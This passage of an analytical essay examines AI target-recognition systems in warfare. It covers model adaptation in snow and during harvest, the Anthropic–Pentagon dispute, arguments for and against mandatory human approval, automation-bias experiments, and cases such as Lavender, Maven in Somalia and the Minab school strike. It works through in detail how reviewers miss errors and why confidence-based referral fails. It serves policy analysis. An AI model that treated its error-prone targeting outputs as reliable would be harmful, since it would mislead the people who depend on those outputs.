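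Some methods go further and change the model while it is in use. The mildest adjusts for changes in the scene's appearance. Many networks adjust the values in each layer by subtracting an average learned in training. Fresh snow shifts those values, but the software can remove much of the shift by recomputing the average from the last few minutes of video. This needs no labels, but it assumes that only the scene's appearance has changed, not the objects in it. If the frames are brighter because the road is full of white lorries, the correction partly hides the lorries.

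A more aggressive method adjusts the model's weights to lower the entropy of its answers, which makes them more confident. Its confidence in "launcher" might rise from 0.60 to 0.90 without any new evidence from the camera. If most of the model's first guesses are right, this can improve its performance when snow has made it less confident. If they are wrong, the adjustment hides the model's uncertainty when an operator most needs to see it. Any tests that the model passed before take-off are also out of date, because its weights have changed. Public measurements of either method on drones in combat are hard to find. Federated training, which shares updates between units, would spread a bad adjustment as readily as a good one.

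### What progress in AI has changed

Progress in general models has weakened the data argument as it applies to training. A developer can now start with no labelled military pictures, as the CLIP tests on Ukrainian video did, and still get most vehicles broadly right. Eight photographs may be enough to start teaching a detector to recognise a specific tank. General models also keep improving at visual tasks. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which tests them on things they tend to miss, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 score well above their predecessors.

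It is harder to say how far this carries over to targeting, because few public tests cover it. SAM 3's makers reported a score of 56.4 on everyday photographs and 15.2 on a collection from 100 specialised fields. That is a large drop, but it is for one model without any adaptation. Nobody seems to have published a test of the strongest general models on overhead military video with camouflage, decoys and bad weather. They might do very well. Armed forces may already know, and would have good reasons not to publish what they know.

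Livingstone reported that Ukraine had offered battlefield data to British companies. The offer suggests that real footage is still valuable, but it doesn't show how valuable, because a company would want the footage even if it improved a recogniser by only a few points.

The argument about testing has hardly weakened. Supporting a claim of less than 1% error still takes about 300 test pictures, whether the model learned from a million labels or from one sentence. A model that anyone can point at a new kind of target by typing a phrase may even need more testing, because each new phrase adds a claim about what the model can recognise. There is still no guarantee outside the tested conditions, although the stronger claim that learned recognisers are useless there looks less plausible than it did in 2018.

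In its February 2026 statement on its contract dispute with the Pentagon, the AI developer Anthropic wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and didn't object in principle to fully autonomous ones, which it said might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

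The Pentagon's public reply, at least as reported in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), was more about authority than reliability. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", and Emil Michael, an undersecretary, accused Amodei of wanting personal control of the US military. An official could agree that a model is too unreliable for a weapon today and still insist that the government, not a supplier, should decide when it is reliable enough.

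Anthropic knows its models' failures better than outsiders do, but it was also trying to win a dispute. Its statement is about large general models as they were in February 2026, so it isn't evidence about the reliability of a small recogniser trained to find one type of radar. Anthropic's objection also doesn't cover a weapon that only follows a marked vehicle. Similar statements from other leading developers are hard to find, so this is one company's judgment.

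### When human approval might make things worse

All of these methods still involve a person somewhere in training. Hua (2020) takes a more radical position in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, arguing that requiring a person to approve each attack may be unnecessary and may even make it harder to comply with the law of war.

Hua bases the argument on the duty in Additional Protocol I to take "constant care" to spare civilians. The treaty doesn't define the phrase, and what it requires depends on what is feasible in the circumstances. Others, such as Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, want a human legal judgment before each attack, because commanders far from the battlefield may lose track of where and when a weapon will strike. Hua replies that a learning weapon could reduce this problem. Intelligence can already overwhelm analysts, and each stage of targeting has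 to wait for the one before. A machine that takes in new information continuously might estimate the danger to civilians more accurately than a person looking at an older summary. If the machine has better information and there isn't enough time for a person to assess the attack, requiring human approval delays the decision without improving it.

Suppose, for example, that a weapon proposes 100 attacks, one of them unlawful, and a hurried reviewer blocks 60% of unlawful attacks and 10% of lawful ones. On average, the reviewer blocks 0.6 unlawful attacks and 9.9 lawful ones. If some of those lawful attacks would have destroyed launchers about to fire on a town, requiring approval could lead to more civilian deaths than it prevents. If 20 of the 100 proposals are unlawful, the same reviewer blocks an average of 12 unlawful attacks and 8 lawful ones, and requiring approval looks much better.

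Instead of approval, Hua supports a test proposed by the legal scholar Alan Schuller, under which the weapon's compliance with the law must be reasonably predictable. Hua would add a stricter requirement based on the principle of military necessity. If designers can program a weapon to minimise harm to civilians, they must make its compliance as predictable as they can.

Hua says this argument is about future weapons. In 2020, deep learning only advised human operators on targets, and Hua accepts that a system able to handle every eventuality could need "impossibly" large data sets. The methods above have weakened that objection, so Hua's case deserves more attention now than it did then.

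The weak point of Hua's proposal is its reliance on continuous learning. Hua's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go by playing against itself. At the end of each game, the program learned for certain who had won. A weapon that tries to minimise civilian deaths needs an equally reliable count of them, but armies often don't have one until weeks later, if ever. A weapon that keeps learning is also no longer the one that somebody showed to be predictably compliant. Freezing the weights would solve that problem but remove most of the advantage Hua expects the weapon to have over a human commander.

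Someone also has to show that the weapon proposes one unlawful attack in 100 and not 20. This requires realistic test cases and people who can establish the right answer to each. Giving up human approval on Hua's terms would therefore increase the need for people who build and check test data.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reach a related position from military practice in *Meaningful Human Command*. They find "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in this debate, too limiting because it assumes fairly simple machines and a person who manages them closely. They would rather treat machines somewhat as many Western armies treat junior officers under "mission command", where a commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed.

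A commander who does this with a lieutenant relies on having seen the lieutenant work. The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues draw on makes trust depend on competence at the assigned task. A recogniser's task changes when the harvest begins or the front moves into a town, so its competence at the old task may no longer be a good reason to trust it.

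## Human approval at the moment of attack

A commander who doubts a target-recognition system can have a person check each of its recommendations before anyone fires. How much this helps depends on how many recommendations are wrong and how many of those errors the reviewer notices.

### The errors that get past a reviewer

Suppose a recogniser makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who examines all of them and catches 80% of the errors lets 20 through, or 2% of the total. If the reviewer has time to examine only 30% of the recommendations and accepts the rest, about 30 of the errors come up for examination and the reviewer catches 24. The other 76 go ahead, or 7.6% of the total. As a formula:

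errors that remain = e × (1 − s × c)

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, s is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer examines, and c is the share of the examined errors that the reviewer catches. Both reviewers are in the loop by the usual definition, and each reviewer's records would contain a human decision on all 1,000 recommendations.

Changed conditions can affect the reviewer as well as the software. Suppose snow raises the recogniser's error rate from 10% to 40%. If the reviewer examines every recommendation and still catches 80% of the errors, 8% of recommendations are wrongly approved. But the snow also covers the vehicles on the reviewer's screen. If that halves the catch rate to 40%, the share wrongly approved rises to 24%.

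Some changes in conditions cause the software to make errors that people rarely make. Almost any analyst can tell a combine harvester from a rocket launcher, so a reviewer would catch most of the software's errors during harvest. But when a truck is covered with canvas, a reviewer looking at the same picture as the software can't tell whether it carries rockets either.

A reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of the recogniser's errors they will catch. A recogniser might misidentify 10% of vehicles, and a reviewer working alone might misidentify 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of vehicles, as in the first example. If the reviewer misidentifies every vehicle that the recogniser does, and an equal number of others, both are wrong on 10% and the reviewer catches none of the recogniser's errors. The reviewer would score 80%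 when tested alone in either case.

If a proper independent check takes five minutes, one reviewer can do 96 in an eight-hour shift. With 1,000 recommendations a day, that reviewer would leave an error rate of about 9.2%, and checking them all would take 11 people. Armies buy this software partly to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Software can collect and pass on information faster than people can, but a person looking for reasons not to attack may need as long as before.

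The reviewer also needs evidence that the recogniser didn't use, such as a view from another angle, a patrol's report or an up-to-date list of schools. Someone who sees only a cropped picture labelled "launcher, 0.94" has the model's input and output but nothing to check them against. The reviewer must also be free to refuse. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation to an impatient superior, some mistaken attacks will go ahead even though the reviewer noticed the error.

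People can fail to check each other even when no AI is involved. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The lead pilot had asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman had not identified the helicopters himself and answered "tally two", meaning only that he could see two of them, but the leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds.

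### Experiments on deference to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite having evidence against it. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the software raised no alert.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with simulated drone strikes, involving 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking them as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes,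 and the instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children.

Participants' first identifications were right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers in 58.3% and 67.3% of cases, and accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3%. Because the robot disagreed at random and most first answers were right, most of its objections would have been wrong, about 72% of them in the laboratory. Participants could not discover this because nobody told them which answers were correct.

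The task was designed to be hard. Participants' average confidence in their first answer was about 55 out of 100, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident than those who didn't. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the adviser is usually better. The online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, but their mistake was to assume this without evidence. Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police.

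Another experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024, gave people visual evidence to check the advice against. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. They had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. In the full sample, participants were especially likely to switch when they believed the adviser was well tested. Automation bias also varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know.

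In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, counting trials where the advice was right as well as those where it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

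Even if we count only wrong advice that contradicted the participant, the cadets' rate was probably around 10%, far below the 58.3% in Holbrook's laboratory. The most obvious reason is that the cadets could compare the aircraft on the screen with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol. The people and the advice also differed, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it fits the view that reviewers resist bad advice better when they have their own evidence.

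The cadets' own identification errors were a bigger weakness than their deference to the AI. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, so they would presumably have got at least 23% wrong unaided. When the AI made the same mistake, they had no reason to reconsider. Adding the 8% who gave up a right answer suggests that cadets would miss about 31% of the AI's errors and catch 69%. The comparable public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, and by the same rough estimate would catch only a third. Being sceptical of machines doesn't make people useful reviewers of a recogniser if they are guessing themselves.

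Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials, which they interpret as a reluctance to trust algorithms. That interpretation seems too strong. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so the figure implies that the study counted cadets as rejecting it nearly nine times out of ten. In most of those cases, the cadets had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

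Unlike the public comparison group, the cadets responded to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Relying on test results is sensible as long as the tests cover present conditions. Reviewers who rely on a recogniser's perfect test record from July will trust it too much after the first snowfall.

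Both experiments may overstate how well human reviewers perform, because participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. An analyst who checks a recogniser's output often sees the box and the label before forming a judgement. Neither experiment measured how often people miss a target that the software doesn't flag.

More accurate software can also lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a recogniser's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and its reviewers relax and catch only 30% of the errors instead of 80%. The error rate after review falls only from 2% to 1.4%. If the front then moves into a town and the recogniser's error rate jumps to 20%, the error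 rate after review rises to 14%. It would have been 4% if the reviewers still caught 80% of the errors.

Airport security partly addresses this problem with some X-ray machines that occasionally add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they find. A targeting unit could similarly put known errors into its analysts' queue, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from acting on them. This would measure how often analysts catch known kinds of error, but not how often they would catch a disguise that nobody has noticed yet.

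People seem to be warier of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, none of the participants advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several objected that a computer doesn't understand morality. They were reporting their own reasons, though, and people don't always notice what influences them. Someone who would never let a program decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable may still believe it when it identifies a vehicle as a launcher.

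### Sending doubtful cases to people

An army that is short of reviewers can use the model's scores to decide which recommendations they examine. Those that score above a threshold proceed without human review, and a person reviews the rest.

Having people review the recommendations that fall below a confidence threshold works well in ordinary conditions, because the model is usually less certain when it is wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations fall below the threshold and contain 70 of the 100 errors, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see will stop 56. That leaves 44 errors, or 4.4% of all recommendations. Reviewing 300 chosen at random would leave 76, or 7.6%.

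The advantage depends entirely on errors having low scores, but a model can be very confident about something unlike anything in its training data. When the harvest begins, the model labels combine harvesters "launcher, 0.94", and they skip review. If only 10 of the 100 errors now fall below the threshold, reviewers catch 8 and the other 92 go ahead. The error rate after review is 9.2%, worse than if the reviewers had picked their 300 cases at random. In the Air Force test that General Simpson described, the model was about 90% confident and perhaps 25% accurate, so a threshold slightly below 0.90 might have sent very few of its mistakes to reviewers.

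Recalibrating the scores on old test pictures won't fix this, because those pictures contain no harvesters. Adding reasons for referral that don't depend on the score is safer. Besides the unfamiliar radar angles that Shaya suggested, these could include a season missing from the training data or five-year-old intelligence about the site. A team should also examine some high-scoring recommendations at random. In this example, a sample of 100 would normally contain about 4 errors, but during the harvest it would contain about 13, a sign that high scores had become less reliable.

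If new conditions do make the model less certain, referrals might rise from 300 a day to 800, with the same few people to handle them. Someone will then be tempted to lower the confidence threshold to reduce the number of referrals.

### Approval in combat

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado, whose crew died. According to the RAF inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms, and they lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot's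 operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The facts are much less certain for Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. Critics and defenders disagree about how people checked its results. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that some officers spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that he was male. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the account of decisions made in seconds is probably wrong. They attribute how the army used Lavender to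 the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

If +972 is right, the check could catch a woman on the list but not a man who resembled a militant in the data. On its figures, 10 percent of the 37,000 people listed, or 3,700, were listed wrongly, and nearly all the men among them would have passed the check. If Kahn and colleagues are right, longer reviews would matter less than a stricter threshold, which only commanders could set.

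In a 2019 attack in Syria, the recogniser's output may have been correct. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven to describe the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

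The detector was right that there was a vehicle, so a more accurate one would have produced the same alert. If Barakat's account is true, the error was about who was inside. Without Maven, it seems nobody would have looked at the vehicle. A detector that finds more objects gives the people who approve attacks more chances to misjudge those objects.

The same investigation, published jointly with the monitoring group Airwars, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's software arrived in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes that killed at least 25 civilians in the two years before the software arrived, and 153 that killed at least 79 in the two years after.

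Most of that rise came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, but with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

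The comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample. The special operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms, so the software may have been off for part of the later period.

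Still, Somalia should have suited Maven fairly well. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the investigation, reports that Maven's models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. If the software made strikes safer there, the effect was too small to outweigh the looser rules. The investigation's narrower claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, therefore seems fair.

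### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, most of them children.

There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the US at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. In July, Associated Press (2026) wrote that at least one US missile had struck the school, but that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings. Satellite pictures examined by Amnesty International (2026) show that by 1 December 2025 a wall separated the school from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. People are also visible in front of the building. Someone who compared the target file with a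 recent picture would have had good reason to stop the attack.

Explanations for why nobody did come mainly from unnamed officials, who blame outdated intelligence that treated the site as a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Egypt Independent cites an official who said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform displayed alerts.

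AI's role in the strike is unresolved. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and that Anthropic's language model Claude works with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Officials familiar with the inquiry thought at the time that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely, according to Samaa TV. Central Command, which ran the operation, declined to comment on AI when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published its account. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported on 23 October that the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but no published official finding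 has confirmed this. David Petraeus, a retired general no longer in the chain of command, told a conference that day that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision.

If a person did make the decision, human approval failed to prevent one of the worst American strikes on civilians in decades, whatever the software contributed. Adding reviewers might not have helped, because the strike reportedly relied on old intelligence. Five reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together miss only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if they worked independently. They would not be independent if they all consulted the same outdated file, and all five would miss the school.

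Checking a newer image would also have taken little effort. The school had stood in the same place for years, so the need for speed is a weak excuse for not checking. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated data meant failing to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software is good at comparing the dates on thousands of target files, which people find tedious. But if staff ignored the earlier alerts, more alerts will help only if someone has to resolve each one before the attack proceeds.

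### When approvals become training labels

When a unit approves hundreds of recommendations a day, it may approve some without anyone examining them. Those approvals would be unreliable training labels, even though collecting them takes no extra work.

The reviewer who examined 30% of 1,000 recommendations approved 900 correct ones and 76 wrong ones, assuming no correct ones were rejected. If the training team saves every approval as a confirmed target, about 7.8% of those labels are wrong. The recogniser was right 90% of the time, but it would seem to be right 97.6% of the time if measured against the reviewer's decisions.

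Retraining on these labels makes the recogniser more confident in its mistakes, as happens when a model labels its own pictures. If the unit refers low-scoring cases to people, fewer harvesters will fall below the threshold and reach a reviewer. In the earlier example, reviewers saw 70% of the errors, and the error rate after review was 4.4%. If they see only 40% after retraining, the rate rises to 6.8%, yet the records will show fewer rejections, which makes the model appear to have improved.

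The experiment by Holbrook and colleagues suggests that teams should save people's first answers, not just their final ones. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement with the robot were right only 53.8% of the time. Those final answers matched the robot's in 58.3% of cases, although the robot would have been right in only about 28%. A team that stored only final answers would get less accurate labels and greatly overestimate the robot's accuracy.

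It would be better to show analysts the picture without the recommendation first, at least for a random sample, and to record their judgment before they see the recommendation. Approvals that nobody examined shouldn't become labels. Pictures taken after an attack can sometimes confirm what the target was, but they exist only for targets that somebody approved, so targets that reviewers wrongly refused would stay in the data labeled as harmless vehicles.

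### Whether to require approval

One good argument for mandatory approval is that copies of a model all make the same mistake. If a thousand munitions carry a recogniser that mistakes harvesters for launchers, every one of them may attack harvesters. A hundred human reviewers will also make mistakes, but they won't all make the same one at the same time, and one who notices an error may warn the others. Requiring approval also makes a particular person answerable for each attack.

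Opponents point out that some attacks leave no time for human approval. A ship under fire from several missiles may have seconds to respond, and jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. Hua argues that a hurried reviewer could even reduce compliance with the law. Requiring approval may also encourage an army to accept a less accurate recogniser because a person will check its results. If developers would require an error rate of 5% from an unsupervised weapon but accept 10% when a reviewer examines 30% of cases, the supervised weapon makes more errors, at 7.6% after review.

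At a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to intervene, and said that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. In many cases, she said, the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

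Mysyshyn's testimony contains no measurements, but it identifies the right things to measure. A rule that requires only a human decision is easy to satisfy without real review. A stronger rule would require armed forces to show how many recommendations each reviewer handles, what evidence the reviewer sees besides the software's output, and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. Reviewers usually have time to meet such a rule when the target is fixed, such as a building, and the case for requiring it there is strong. For defence against incoming missiles, approving each shot may add very little, and limits on where and when a crew can switch the system on would probably help more.

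On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

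In May 2025, a provisional text from the UN expert group, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". People are most exposed to that bias when software recommends a target and they decide whether to attack it. The decision-support systems used in Gaza and Iran work this way, but rules that cover only autonomous weapons could leave them out.
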